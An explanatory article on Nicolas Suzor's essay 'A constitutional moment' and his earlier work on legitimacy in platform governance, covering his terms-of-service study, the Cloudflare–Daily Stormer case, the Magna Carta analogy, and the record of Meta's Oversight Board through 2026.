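# Nicolas Suzor's essay "A constitutional moment: How we might reimagine platform governance"

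## Suzor's earlier work on the rules of private platforms, 2010 to 2018

"A constitutional moment: How we might reimagine platform governance" is a four-page essay by Nicolas Suzor, an Australian law professor, in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. It is about how the public might hold technology companies accountable for their power over the people who use their services. The essay builds on ideas Suzor developed over about ten years of writing about that problem, first in articles on virtual worlds and other online communities and later in articles on social media.

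Suzor is a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. His QUT staff profile, *Professor Nicolas Suzor*, lists degrees in law and information technology and a university prize for his doctoral thesis in 2010. He has also campaigned for the rights of internet users, and the *Biography* page on his website lists board seats at two groups that defend those rights, Electronic Frontiers Australia and Digital Rights Watch. He discloses on the same page that he has advised Facebook and Google, accepting travel costs but no fee, and that since 2020 he has sat on the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review some of its decisions about users' posts.

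### What it means for a platform to govern

A platform is an online service, such as Facebook or YouTube, where users post and find content under the company's rules. Suzor often writes about the wider class of intermediaries, companies that stand between internet users, including platforms, search engines, hosts and network providers. In his 2019 book *Lawless*, he describes these companies as governing through policies, algorithms and design. Policies set what users may post, algorithms sort what they see, and design determines what they are able to do. For example, a site can effectively ban anonymous posting by offering no way to do it, even without a written rule.

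This is a weaker kind of power than a state's. Facebook has no police and cannot tax or imprison anyone. Suzor thinks it would be "disastrous" to hold companies directly to the standards we set for governments. But he thinks they need legitimacy, by which he means a common acceptance among the governed that those with power over them are entitled to it.

*Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016), a draft of the article Suzor published two years later, opens with a dispute over Facebook's terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use a platform. In 2009 users protested against a change to the terms. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded by calling the terms "the governing document" of the site and promising users a say in them. Facebook set up a vote on future changes, which would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. By the end of 2012 it had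 abandoned binding votes and pushed through a disputed privacy policy. Of the 668,872 people who voted on those changes, 88% were against, but turnout was under 1% in a user base of more than a billion.

### The gap between constitution and contract

Zuckerberg's phrase had no legal meaning, and Suzor's argument starts there. Constitutional rights usually bind the state, so a person can invoke free speech or a fair hearing against a government department but almost never against a company. A platform's users have a contract instead, and a judge applying contract law asks whether they agreed to it, which they did by signing up. If they dislike how the company runs the platform, their legal options are more or less limited to leaving.

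In *Lawless*, Suzor describes how the law strongly favors platforms over users in the United States, where many of the large platforms are based. The First Amendment forbids the government to interfere with speech. Because the companies are private speakers and owners, it protects their power to control what appears on their services and gives users no protection from them. Federal statute also generally shields the companies from liability, both for what users post and for taking posts down.

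Suzor's draft argues that users' consent to the contract is too weak to protect them, even though nobody has to join Facebook. The great majority of users do not read the terms, and they are bad at valuing rights they might need one day. Platforms' rules also differ little, and leaving means losing touch with the people who stay. Suzor also rejects the idea that the arrangement is purely private, because the state grants the property rights and its courts enforce the contracts. Governments also pressure platforms to remove speech or hand over data that constitutional limits would stop them from censoring or collecting themselves.

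The companies use the same contract to reserve complete control over the service in their dealings with users and to disclaim responsibility to everyone else (copyright owners, victims of abuse, governments) for what those users do. In 2016, Suzor thought this position was becoming harder to maintain. Google alone was then receiving over 65 million copyright takedown requests a month for its search results, and the apparent success of copyright removal had encouraged other groups to ask for hate speech, revenge porn and extremism to be removed in the same way.

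### From virtual worlds to social media

Suzor first proposed using the rule of law to approach this gap in a 2010 article, "The Role of the Rule of Law in Virtual Communities". The rule of law is the principle that power is exercised through known, stable and fairly applied rules, and not at the ruler's whim. Lawyers had mostly applied it to states. In *Order Supported by Law*, Suzor (2012) sums up the earlier article as claiming that the rule of law is itself a contested debate about the limits of governing power. The article also claimed that the rule of law reveals a point ordinary contract thinking misses, that the contract sets those limits in an online community.

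The 2012 article discusses how companies punish users who break their rules. A company can expel a player who cheats in an online game, or a member of a network who sets up a false identity against its rules, and Suzor thinks lawyers underestimate how much expulsion can hurt. If expulsion fails and the company goes to court, contract law offers it compensation for loss, which is a poor way to keep order. So companies had begun to turn to copyright, tort and even criminal law. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), one of the cases Suzor cites, prosecutors tried to apply a federal computer-crime statute to a person who had created a false persona on MySpace in breach of its terms.

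Suzor wanted courts to refuse that kind of help because he thought a private community lacks the legitimacy to make rules that the state punishes people for breaking. He argued that judges should let a provider enforce rules that fit the community's norms, but not rules that it has not properly published, has not been enforcing, or has imposed without users' consent. Where a provider's own sanctions do not work, a court could grant equitable relief, such as an order to stop, without adding a penalty.

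Suzor's 2012 argument was advice to judges, but by 2016 he was addressing a much wider audience and treating the rule of law as a vocabulary for users, campaigners and companies to argue in. In *Digital Constitutionalism*, the published version of the draft, Suzor (2018) says the values of the rule of law supply "a language to name and work through" people's complaints about platforms. Digital constitutionalism is the larger project of applying constitutional ideas about limited power to the digital world, including private companies. The drawback of addressing this wider audience is that a vocabulary has no force until somebody with leverage over a company decides to use it, whereas a judge who accepts the 2012 argument can act on it immediately.

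### The tests of legitimate governance

The 2016 draft groups the values into five sets of concerns.

Suzor starts with consent, which he says requires more than clicking to agree. The important rules must be clear, well known and unsurprising, the company must consult users on changes, and people must be able to leave without losing the work they put in or their contact with friends. Transparency means that a company accounts for what it does, at a minimum by publishing useful summaries and details of how it enforces its rules. Equality and predictability require that rules apply to everyone alike and stay stable enough to guide behaviour, and that the company gives reasons when it decides against someone. Due process means fair procedure for the person affected, with valid criteria before the decision and an appeal and independent review after it.

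The remaining test is respect for substantive human rights, such as freedom of expression, and Suzor calls it perhaps the most contested. People who agree that a removed post deserves an explanation may disagree about whether it should have been removed. Many theorists therefore leave such rights out of the rule of law and use a "thin" version limited to procedure. Suzor includes them in the draft but admits there is little consensus on how much responsibility companies bear. The abstract of the published article lists only the other four tests.

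He does not treat any of this as a code, because a small forum for one hobby or one faith may have good reasons to be choosy about its members, and a single standard for every site would threaten the variety that made the internet attractive. This is sensible, but it leaves open which platforms owe their users which protections, and how badly a company has to do before its rule stops being legitimate. A companion article, *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance* (Suzor, Van Geelen and West, 2018), reviewed existing research to help scholars rank intermediaries against human rights values and principles of legitimate governance, across companies and over time.

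### Fifteen contracts

To assess platforms, Suzor read their terms of service. The conference paper *The Responsibilities of Platforms* (Suzor, 2016) and the draft both describe the sample as fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms. The abstract of the 2018 article gives fourteen and does not identify the platform that was dropped. The detailed results below come from the draft.

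Suzor chose the platforms by traffic, using a public ranking that averaged one global and two American measures. They ranged from large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to smaller ones such as Meetup, Flickr and Ask.fm. He examined each contract on five issues: limits on the company's power, procedures for suspending and closing accounts, transparency, how the rules change, and dispute resolution.

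Every contract gave the owner broad discretion. Most let the company close an account at any time, and most added that it could do so for any reason or none. Facebook and Instagram, which it owned, were the exception. Facebook's older terms had allowed termination "for any reason, or no reason"; the newer ones required a breach of the "letter or spirit" of the rules, or some risk to the company. Suzor considers this the most generous clause in the sample but still thinks it left Facebook with almost complete control. He seems right, because "spirit" and "risk" are such broad terms.

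| Issue | What Suzor found in the contracts |
|---|---|
| Removing posts | All reserved a power to remove anything users post |
| Clarity | More than half used plainer English; many were still too long and complex for lay readers |
| Changing the rules | All allowed the company to change terms on its own; about half promised to notify users |
| Internal appeals | None set up a formal process |
| Going to law | Six required binding arbitration, with the company paying the costs in three; almost all sent disputes to the company's home jurisdiction |
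| Compensation | All limited the company's liability, often to nothing or to about $100 |

Several companies left users to keep checking the terms for changes. Only Facebook promised users a chance to comment before a change took effect. Suzor judged that the clauses together left users no realistic chance of challenging a decision in any formal legal process.

The finding is strong evidence of what companies were entitled to do but much weaker evidence of what they did, because a company may treat its users better or worse than its contract suggests. Suzor says that these clauses are a last line of defence, seldom used in court, and that the next step is to study enforcement, for which good data was hard to get. Outsiders had to rely on users' anecdotes and occasional leaks, such as the moderators' manuals that the website Gawker obtained from Facebook's outsourced operation in 2012. Suzor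 also describes the sample as heavily Western and American, and it omits YouTube and Reddit.

### Cloudflare and The Daily Stormer

A case involving a company most internet users have never dealt with best shows what the tests are for. In August 2017 white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, and one of them drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer. The neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer mocked her, and people on its forums and chat channels planned to send armed agitators to her funeral. GoDaddy, which had registered the site's domain name, dropped the site. It moved to Google's domain service, which cancelled its registration within hours and froze the name so that it could not move to another registrar.

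Then Cloudflare cancelled its contracts with The Daily Stormer. Cloudflare, an intermediary but not a platform, stores copies of its clients' websites around the world so that they load faster, and protects them from attackers who try to knock sites offline by flooding them with fake requests. The Daily Stormer was so hated that it was unlikely to last on the open web without that protection, and one would-be attacker had already asked Cloudflare to stop providing it.

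In a memo to staff, which Suzor quotes at length, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet. "Let me be clear: this was an arbitrary decision," he wrote, adding that no one should have that power.

Cloudflare passes the consent test only formally. Its terms allowed it to drop a customer at its sole discretion, but it had advertised since 2013 that it had never done so under political pressure, and it had assured customers that it would exhaust every legal remedy first, so the decision came as a surprise. It was more transparent than most companies, since Prince explained himself in public. It failed on predictability because the decision departed from what he had discussed with his senior team the day before, and other customers could not work out from his stated reason (that the site's operators were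 "assholes" and he had had enough) what would get them dropped. It also lacked due process, since Prince rang his legal team and had another team switch the service off, with no independent check on him. Human rights arguments support both the site's freedom to publish and the protection of the people it was threatening.

Suzor objects that a chief executive in a bad mood could just as easily cut off a site that deserves better, and that its owners would have no recourse. His objection doesn't depend on sympathy for The Daily Stormer. Cloudflare could have published a rule against customers who organise violence, given notice and reasons, and allowed an appeal to someone other than Prince, and the site might still have lost its service.

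The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for free speech online, drew the stronger conclusion that neither governments nor companies should decide who gets to speak. It also pointed out that a firm like Cloudflare can only cut off a whole site, not remove a single post. Suzor takes the worry seriously but does not fully agree. The Daily Stormer would probably be illegal in Germany or France, but those countries can hardly enforce their laws against a site that can move abroad unless someone acts at the infrastructure level.

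Prince thought such decisions should be left to police, legislators and courts, which have the political legitimacy that companies lack. Suzor shares his concern but doubts his solution, because courts are too slow and expensive to deal with abuse or copyright infringement on the scale of the internet. If Suzor is right, companies will have to provide much of the fair procedure themselves, and they have little reason to limit their own power unless someone makes them. In *Lawless*, he argued that companies were finally under pressure to do so, and called this a "constitutional moment".

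## What the essay argues, 2019 to 2020

Cambridge University Press published Suzor's book *Lawless* in mid-2019, and later that year he presented its argument in "A constitutional moment". Claims about the essay here are based only on its abstract. The fuller argument comes from *Lawless* and Suzor's overview of the book.

Either 2019 or 2020 is a defensible date for Suzor's essay, though people could probably first read it in 2019. Scholars often cite it as a 2020 work because of the date on the journal volume. dblp's *Computer Law & Security Review, Volume 36* (2020) lists it as article 105381 in the April 2020 volume. But the journal planned to release it earlier. Zingales (2019), in *CPR session (27/11) and informal meeting (26/11)*, a notice to colleagues from one of the issue's editors, announced free online access from 27 November 2019 and a hundred printed copies to hand out in Berlin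 that day. A university record for José van Dijck's essay in the same issue, *Governing digital societies* (2019), lists 27 November 2019 as its online date and April 2020 as its publication date.

The Berlin event was a session of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. At the session, a coalition on platform responsibility marked its fifth year, and the agenda listed Suzor on a panel with a speaker from Facebook. The special issue had three introductory essays, by Suzor, Van Dijck and Harold Feld. Van Dijck asks who should look after public values in societies that depend on commercial platforms, and Feld argues for a statute, a Digital Platform Act.

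In the abstract of *A Constitutional Moment* (2019), Suzor writes that states around the world are launching major efforts to regulate the internet. Some of these apply directly to users, others to the companies that provide access and content services. He adds that the giant technology companies face unprecedented scrutiny of their policies, decisions and service design. Suzor sees this as an opportunity to rethink how the internet should be governed, how to hold power to account, "and whose values prevail". Fairer procedures would do much to hold power to account, but they don't settle whose values should prevail, and the argument of *Lawless* is much stronger on procedure than on values.

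### Why Suzor thought companies were losing consent

Most businesses set their own rules without anyone calling them illegitimate, because customers who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. Suzor accepts that this reasoning used to cover technology companies too. He writes that if they merely serve consumers who are free to leave, their conduct is almost certainly legitimate, even if their rules are vague or their enforcement is arbitrary. But he thinks this justification weakens as people see how much influence the companies have over their lives, and that the companies have slowly been losing the public acceptance they need.

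Every scandal adds to the pressure on technology companies. The chapter *The Role of States and Binding Law* (Suzor, 2019) begins with a January 2018 article in *The Economist* that warned of a coming "techlash" against Amazon, Facebook, Google and others. Public opinion turned suddenly against all the major companies that year, as the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 American election unfolded.

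Suzor says that few of the critics putting pressure on technology companies are campaigning for due process. Parts of the news media lost badly in the move to digital and blame the companies for it. Some governments want to protect their citizens from dangers online, or at least to appear to, while others want to use the companies to control their citizens.

Suzor argues that the companies cannot keep making decisions in secret indefinitely. However well-meaning their executives are, people will suspect them of bias, incompetence or worse, and they will have no good way to answer. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to accept some limits, because a decision is easier to defend when they can show how they made it.

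The claim about lost consent is harder to establish than the claim about pressure. Bad press shows that journalists and politicians had turned against the companies, but huge numbers of people kept using the services. Suzor can reply, as in his earlier work, that using a service is not consenting to how it is run. But if continued use is weak evidence of consent, it is hard to say how much consent the companies ever had or have lost, and his overview gives no survey figures. The argument could still rest on the weaker claim that the companies had begun to feel they must justify themselves. In the book's opening chapter, Suzor reports that many people inside the major companies were working hard to improve how the companies made decisions, and that some companies had concluded that such change would best come from within.

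Suzor uses "constitutional moment" to mean a time when deep change is possible and people can demand more from those who govern their digital lives. He says change "might be possible but is by no means guaranteed", since rulers rarely give up power voluntarily. Celeste (2020), in *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age*, also wrote of "a new constitutional moment", but meant the strain that the digital revolution is putting on existing constitutional law. Suzor's use of the term is more political, and he thinks people could miss the moment.

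### Agreeing on limits and making companies accept them

Suzor argues that society has to work out what limits it wants on platform companies' power, and then build enough agreement and pressure to make the companies adopt them.

Suzor argues against holding companies to the full standard for governments, partly because of the cost. We accept a great deal of bureaucracy to keep states in check because they run schools, roads and health care as well as the police. A court-style hearing for every deleted comment would cost far more than most of those decisions are worth. This argument is persuasive for a single comment but less so for someone who loses an account they earn their living from, and Suzor doesn't say exactly where the standard should fall between the two. He says people don't yet agree on what limits they want.

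Suzor thinks human rights are probably the best tool for reaching one. They give campaigners in different countries a shared set of values to cite, and a company can adopt them voluntarily before any law requires it. They can also guide legislators who want to write binding obligations. But he admits that human rights have no enforcement mechanism of their own and are not enough to hold the companies accountable. A campaigner who shows that a company has violated freedom of expression still needs some way to make the company care.

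This is why the second task matters. Suzor asks academics, journalists and activists to coordinate their pressure on the companies, and concerned users to support them. He also wants researchers to develop new methods for studying systems made of people and software across many countries, which requires better data from the companies. Without that research, critics must rely on anecdotes and leaks, a limitation that hampered his own study of terms of service.

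### The proposals

Suzor asks fairly modest things of the companies. They should improve transparency immediately, so that people can understand both the decisions that affect them and the system as a whole. They should hire human rights lawyers with the authority to review technical features and business practices. They should write clearer rules and justify them better, work more closely with outside experts, campaign groups and regulators, and find ways for users to participate meaningfully. They should also experiment with independent review and with appeals that can deal with the mistakes they will inevitably make.

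A chapter on Facebook in Myanmar, *What Should We Expect of Intermediaries?* (2019), shows why better rules are not enough. Facebook already banned hate speech and incitement to violence, but it enforced those bans poorly during the crisis over the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Hundreds of military personnel used fake accounts to spread propaganda against the Rohingya. According to a human rights group that Suzor cites, official government pages also used dehumanizing language about them. A clearer policy would have changed little. Facebook needed to notice what was happening and enforce the policy it had, and human rights lawyers with real influence might have pressed it to do so.

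Most of these proposals rely on the company to restrain itself. Suzor (2019) explains in *Protecting Fundamental Rights*, another chapter of the book, that he uses the term constitutionalisation to mean particularly the limits that companies impose on their own power. He called this "self-constitutionalization" in *New book* (Suzor, 2019), which announced the book to fellow researchers.

The problem with a company setting its own limits is that it can usually withdraw them without anyone's permission, as Facebook did with its binding votes and Cloudflare did with its assurances to customers.

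Suzor proposes new institutions outside the companies to monitor whether companies keep their commitments, to address wrongdoing, and to keep up the pressure after a scandal has left the news. He sees a role for courts and legislatures, but he wants something quicker for day-to-day governance. He says the new institutions do not exist yet and that "we will have to invent them". His overview doesn't say who would pay for them or what they could do to a company that ignored them. This is a serious gap, because the rest of the plan depends on someone being able to make companies keep their commitments.

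### Pressure for fairness or for removals

Suzor's argument depends on public pressure making companies fairer, but that pressure may just make them delete more. When a company is unsure about a post, removing it is usually safer. A company that leaves up a post it should have removed can face bad headlines, angry advertisers and, under some new laws, penalties. If it removes a post it should have left alone, usually only the user complains, and they have almost no legal claim.

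People working on internet policy had worried for years that companies would remove too much content. EuroDIG's *Intermediaries and human rights* (2016), the published messages of a European conference, said that limits on intermediaries' liability help to avoid "overcompliance", meaning that companies remove more than the law requires. It also said that intermediaries cannot be the internet's "cheap police". Companies have a clear incentive to over-remove when they can be held liable for what users post, but these warnings don't measure how often it happens.

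In the opening chapter, Suzor says companies have become the preferred way to enforce the law online because they can influence large numbers of people cheaply, but that this efficiency always sacrifices due process. He notes that governments want companies to remove hate speech and disinformation, and that the copyright industries have lobbied for years to make domain registrars confiscate the names of piracy sites and payment companies cut off their money. He thinks laws of this kind often create new problems because they deal with content and ignore the process of governing. He therefore argues that people should direct their pressure at the process, and ask how a company decides as well as what it decides.

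Fair procedure is the right thing to ask for, but it is difficult to organise people around. Few of those who wanted The Daily Stormer offline were likely to campaign for a better appeals procedure at Cloudflare. The hosting company DigitalOcean cut off the same site and a crowdfunding service for hate speech, explaining that technology has a part to play in preventing hate crimes. Its critics had got the result they wanted, so a demand for fair procedure would have had to come from others, probably lawyers, academics and digital rights groups. They are a much smaller constituency than the angry public in Suzor's account of the moment.

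He also warns against governments using the moment to overreach. He says some new laws try to enlist companies in illegitimate spying and censorship, and he asks readers to resist restrictions that unjustifiably limit freedom or threaten innovation. His coalition is in an awkward position because it needs regulators' help against the companies and sometimes the companies' help against governments. Suzor accepts this and wants the new institutions to hold both governments and companies to account. Myanmar is a good reason to do so, since the government there was among the worst abusers of the platform.

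### What the public accepts and what rights require

Suzor's idea of legitimacy has a second problem. He ties legitimacy to public acceptance, so what it requires changes with context and with how much people expect of those in power. This can conflict with his description of human rights as universally agreed values that companies and governments should promote.

Suppose most users of a platform want it to remove posts about an unpopular religion. The company consults them, publishes a clear rule, applies it evenly and offers appeals, and the public accepts the result. Despite the fair procedure, the company has still silenced people for their faith. The rule looks legitimate if legitimacy comes only from public acceptance, but not if legitimacy also requires respect for freedom of expression and religion.

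Suzor says ordinary law gets its legitimacy from democratic institutions together with constitutional limits that protect citizens' rights. By analogy, the approval of a platform's users would not be enough to make its rules legitimate. But a state with a working constitution has courts that can overrule the majority, and a platform under public pressure has no similar check unless somebody creates one. For companies, Suzor mostly treats human rights as a common language for building consensus about what to expect of them. This helps when people accept freedom of expression and disagree about a particular post, but much less when the majority doesn't want a minority to have that right.

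It is also unclear who the public is. American and German users, for example, may expect different things of a rule on hateful speech, and one worldwide rule will disappoint some of them. Barrie Sander takes a more definite position in an article on platform moderation, asking companies to align the content of their rules with international human rights law and meet standards of transparency and oversight. That would give the religious minority a better claim, but people would have to accept a standard they may not have chosen. Suzor emphasizes consent partly to avoid this.

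### The Magna Carta comparison

Suzor illustrates a constitutional moment with Magna Carta, the charter that English barons won from King John in 1215. He takes up a call by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, for a Magna Carta for the digital age. In the chapter *Constitutionalizing Internet Governance* (2019), he tells how John taxed heavily to pay for a disastrous war in France and used the justice system to imprison opponents and extort money from his lords. Rebel barons met the king at Runnymede and negotiated a peace that promised an end to arbitrary rule. Suzor quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who called the charter "the greatest constitutional document of all times".

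The comparison is apt in that the barons left John on the throne and demanded that he rule within limits, and Suzor would likewise leave the companies running their services. Suzor describes a king who ruled by might and divine right, but according to a speech on the charter published by the UK Supreme Court (2015), medieval kings were never absolute. They had little money and few officials, so they could not govern without at least the tacit support of their subjects. This helps Suzor's comparison, because such a king is closer to the technology company he describes, which depends on acceptance and is losing it.

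The Magna Carta comparison works less well on the question of who sets the limits. Nobles defined the charter and forced it on the king, as The Week's *What the internet forgets about the Magna Carta* points out, and the liberties they secured were largely their own. The groups with comparable leverage over a platform today are governments, advertisers and large copyright owners. If they dictated the terms, ordinary users might get very little. Suzor hopes that users and campaigners can organise well enough to avoid this, but his main remedy is for companies to write their own limits, which the king did not do.

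Magna Carta also failed at first. Krygier, a scholar of the rule of law, describes its "votaries" as tracing everything from jury trial to representative government back to it. But according to the description of Hazell and Melton's *Magna Carta and its modern legacy* (2015), the charter was a failure in 1215, "abrogated within months". John had agreed to limits while rebels were in the field against him. A company that makes promises during a scandal may likewise abandon them once the headlines stop, so Suzor's argument most needs his proposals for outside institutions, which are the least developed.

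## The Oversight Board and the test of public pressure, 2018 to 2026

Facebook had been working for a year on an outside body to review its decisions when "A constitutional moment" appeared. Mark Zuckerberg compared the body to a supreme court when he first suggested it. On 15 November 2018 he announced that by the end of 2019 users would be able to appeal content decisions to an independent body, whose rulings would be transparent and binding. Douek (2019), in *Facebook's Oversight Board*, calls this "one of the most ambitious constitutional projects of the modern era".

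The essay therefore can't have led to the Oversight Board, and neither can *Lawless*, which came out in mid-2019. But the Board did grow out of the kind of pressure Suzor describes. Kate Klonick, an American law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, writes that Zuckerberg made his announcement "after years of entreaty from the press, advocacy groups, and users". The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, begins with the public anger in 2018 over Facebook's failures in Myanmar and over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal details of millions of users without their consent. So the Board's history is useful evidence on whether people can turn a scandal into a lasting limit on a company's power.

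Facebook released a draft charter in January 2019. Clegg's *Charting a Course for an Oversight Board for Content Decisions* left open the number of members, the length of their terms and how they would choose cases. Clegg promised six months of workshops in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi and other cities, and invited proposals from groups that Facebook did not usually work with. Harris announced the final charter that September in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) introduced the first 20 members, including Suzor, in May 2020. They chose their first cases in October and issued their first decisions in January 2021, about a year after Zuckerberg's deadline.

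### How the Board works

Users who have exhausted the appeals that Meta (called Facebook until 2021) offers on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can take their case to the Board. Meta can also refer cases. The members choose only a tiny share of these cases. Suzor explained in Times Higher Education's *Scholars overseeing Facebook* (2021) that a subcommittee picks the most important cases, which then go at random to five-member panels, and that the Board invites public comments on them.

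The members ask whether Meta followed its own rules and whether those rules respect international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer at New York University who sits on the Board, compares this to judicial review in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast discussion published by Lawfare. The Board can find that a moderator applied a bad rule correctly, just as a court can find that an official correctly applied an unconstitutional statute. This gives an unpopular minority some protection from a rule that most users support. Suzor's account of legitimacy was weak on this point.

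The Board has limited power to change a bad rule. The Oversight Board (2024) states on its home page that Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are only advisory, although Meta must respond to them publicly.

The Board's reach has grown. In early 2021 users could appeal only against removals, but the Board now also hears complaints about posts that Meta has left up. Turner (2026), in Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that the Board was to review, for the first time, the company's approach to disabling accounts. The Board had been deciding cases for about five years without such a review, which was a serious gap because Suzor had warned in 2012 that lawyers underestimate the harm of expulsion.

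Meta's control over appointments has shrunk. It chose the first members, and Harris (2022) wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that the company and the Board were still selecting new ones together. According to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*, Meta has had no part in choosing members since April 2023 and cannot remove them.

Meta still funds the Oversight Board, but it pays into an irrevocable trust and cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling. The Board's *How We Are Governed* explains that the trust owns a separate company, which employs the staff. This arrangement protects the Board from sudden retaliation, though Meta can decide whether to pay again when the money runs out.

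Suzor had asked companies to experiment with independent review and called for new institutions outside them. The Board is the kind of experiment he wanted, but it is only partly outside the company. Its members publish their reasons and do not answer to Meta, but Meta created the governing documents that determine which of the Board's decisions bind the company. The Board is still much harder to undo than the user votes that Facebook abandoned in 2012.

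The Board does least for participation. The Australian Digital Alliance, which congratulated Suzor on his appointment, quoted his call for "fair, accountable and participatory means to make and enforce the rules". Anyone can comment on a case or nominate a member, but users have no vote on who joins the Board or on Meta's rules.

### Suzor's reasons for joining and his critics

Suzor had his own doubts about the Board. The introduction to *Welcome Development or Waste of Time?* (Geist, 2020) describes him as a critic of Facebook who had raised concerns about the Board when the company first announced it, but doesn't list them. Suzor told Times Higher Education that he had spent ten years "yelling at tech companies to do better" and saw the Board as a chance to apply what he had learned. He called it "a cool experiment" with no guarantee of success, and wanted to see how far he could push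 Facebook to bring its practices into line with human rights. He again used Myanmar as his example of what was at stake, saying the company had had no idea how to moderate speech there.

He also rejected the supreme court comparison because it "takes attention away from the fact that this is a private company". He said he didn't want to suggest that the Board removed the need for real public oversight and legislation. He saw its role as doing the parts of regulation that governments can't, such as covering what they can't legislate for and deciding disputes they can't reach. He had taken the same position in *Lawless*.

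Times Higher Education also interviewed two American law professors who thought the Board was worse than useless. Julie Cohen of Georgetown University called it "accountability theatre". She mainly objected that it had no binding say over the parts of Facebook that do the most damage, which are the profiling of users and the algorithms that promote whatever gets the most clicks, often the most outrageous content. She added that the Board cost Facebook little and might save it a lot if it helped to keep regulation away. Laurence Tribe of Harvard had joined a rival group of critics that called itself the "Real Facebook Oversight Board". He said Facebook was using the Board to generate "a patina of legitimacy", and had appointed scholars to make it look objective and well informed.

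The Board could already order Facebook to restore a post, so Cohen went too far in saying that it had no authority to dictate anything. But she was right about the algorithms, because the Board can only recommend changes to them, though it says that Meta has made some. Suzor acknowledged that some scholars think Facebook's design makes it impossible to reform, but said he was "more pragmatic" and thought improvements could still have a dramatic effect on people's rights and safety.

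The charge that the Board protects Meta from regulation is harder to assess. Yoshino says that he has seen no evidence of it and that the Board did not slow down the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. As a Board member he has a reason to think so. The European law is still a fair point in his favour, though it doesn't show whether American politicians would have done more without the Board. Tribe's complaint also stands, since a company can gain respectability from a board even if governments regulate the company.

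A later academic study, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, calls the result "a tremendous missed opportunity" and draws lessons from it for the design of future bodies. The study implies that a board of this kind could have done better, whereas Tribe and Cohen saw the Board mainly as cover for Facebook.

### What the Board has made Meta do

By 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino says that Meta has always obeyed the rulings on posts. The hardest case he mentions is a video of a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. The Board thought the speech incited violence against Hun Sen's opponents. Meta disagreed and had reason to fear that Hun Sen would block Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but it removed the video.

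Yoshino nevertheless thinks the recommendations have done more good than the rulings. Many of the rulings correct obvious mistakes that a careful moderator would have caught, and fixing one post doesn't help the next person in the same position, whereas a recommendation can change how Meta treats everyone. Following the Board's advice, Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they broke, lets them explain the context of a post when they appeal, and offers many first-time offenders a short course instead of a penalty. In February 2024 users made more than 7 million appeals against removals under the hateful conduct rules, and 80% of them added context. Suzor had been asking for years for reasons and fair procedures like these, which a panel of five could not provide case by case.

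The five-year review also tries to measure the effect on speech. Meta had been removing a Persian slogan against Iran's supreme leader as a threat, although protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". After Meta changed its position, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The protests themselves may have caused some of the rise, but this before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a count of recommendations.

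The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations, and Yoshino says over 75% "by our count". The Board's home page, however, lists 60% of more than 250 recommendations as implemented or in progress. The home page figures are probably out of date, because Meta says it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Still, a figure that includes work in progress should be higher than one that doesn't. A percentage also counts a small change to a notice the same as a change that loses Meta money or users. The 75% suggests that Meta takes the advice seriously, but it is little evidence of how Meta responds when following the advice would lose it money or users.

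Two decisions of 17 September 2026 show the limits of the Board's power. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerned a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human at Meta reviewed it. The other person then appealed to the Board. After the Board raised the case, Meta examined the video and decided that it broke no rule and needed no label.

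The Board ordered Meta to remove the first video as hate speech, about ten months after a user had posted it. In the second case, it ordered Meta to remove a fake video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and that Meta had 60 days to respond. The Board wanted Meta to use warning labels more widely and to increase the penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive fakes. Meta had to remove both videos but could refuse all nine recommendations.

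A majority of the members read the councillor's video as accusing refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. The members also split over whether a video like this should get a strong label, get a mild one or be removed as misinformation. They all worked from the same rules and human rights law, which gave them the common language Suzor had hoped for, but they still had to settle the result by majority.

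The Oversight Board had even less leverage in October, when its co-chairs criticised Meta's handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Before the American midterms, Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. In Brazil, it had wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of President Lula, who was running for re-election. According to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026), Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs replied that Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error and that the company should have sent the Brazilian case to expert reviewers.

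They also pointed out that after Brazil's 2022 election the Board had called on Meta to publish figures on how effective its election work is. Meta publishes counts of its actions, such as account removals, but had still not published measures of how effective its enforcement is. Outsiders would need such measures to tell a rare glitch from a regular failure, and the Board cannot compel Meta to provide them.

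### Why other companies did not follow

Facebook hoped the Board would become a model for the industry, and at one stage people imagined other platforms joining it, but none has. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Klonick says several companies, including TikTok, considered creating their own boards, and that she spoke informally to a few people at YouTube. The companies decided against it mainly because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was in 2018, when Zuckerberg had very little to lose.

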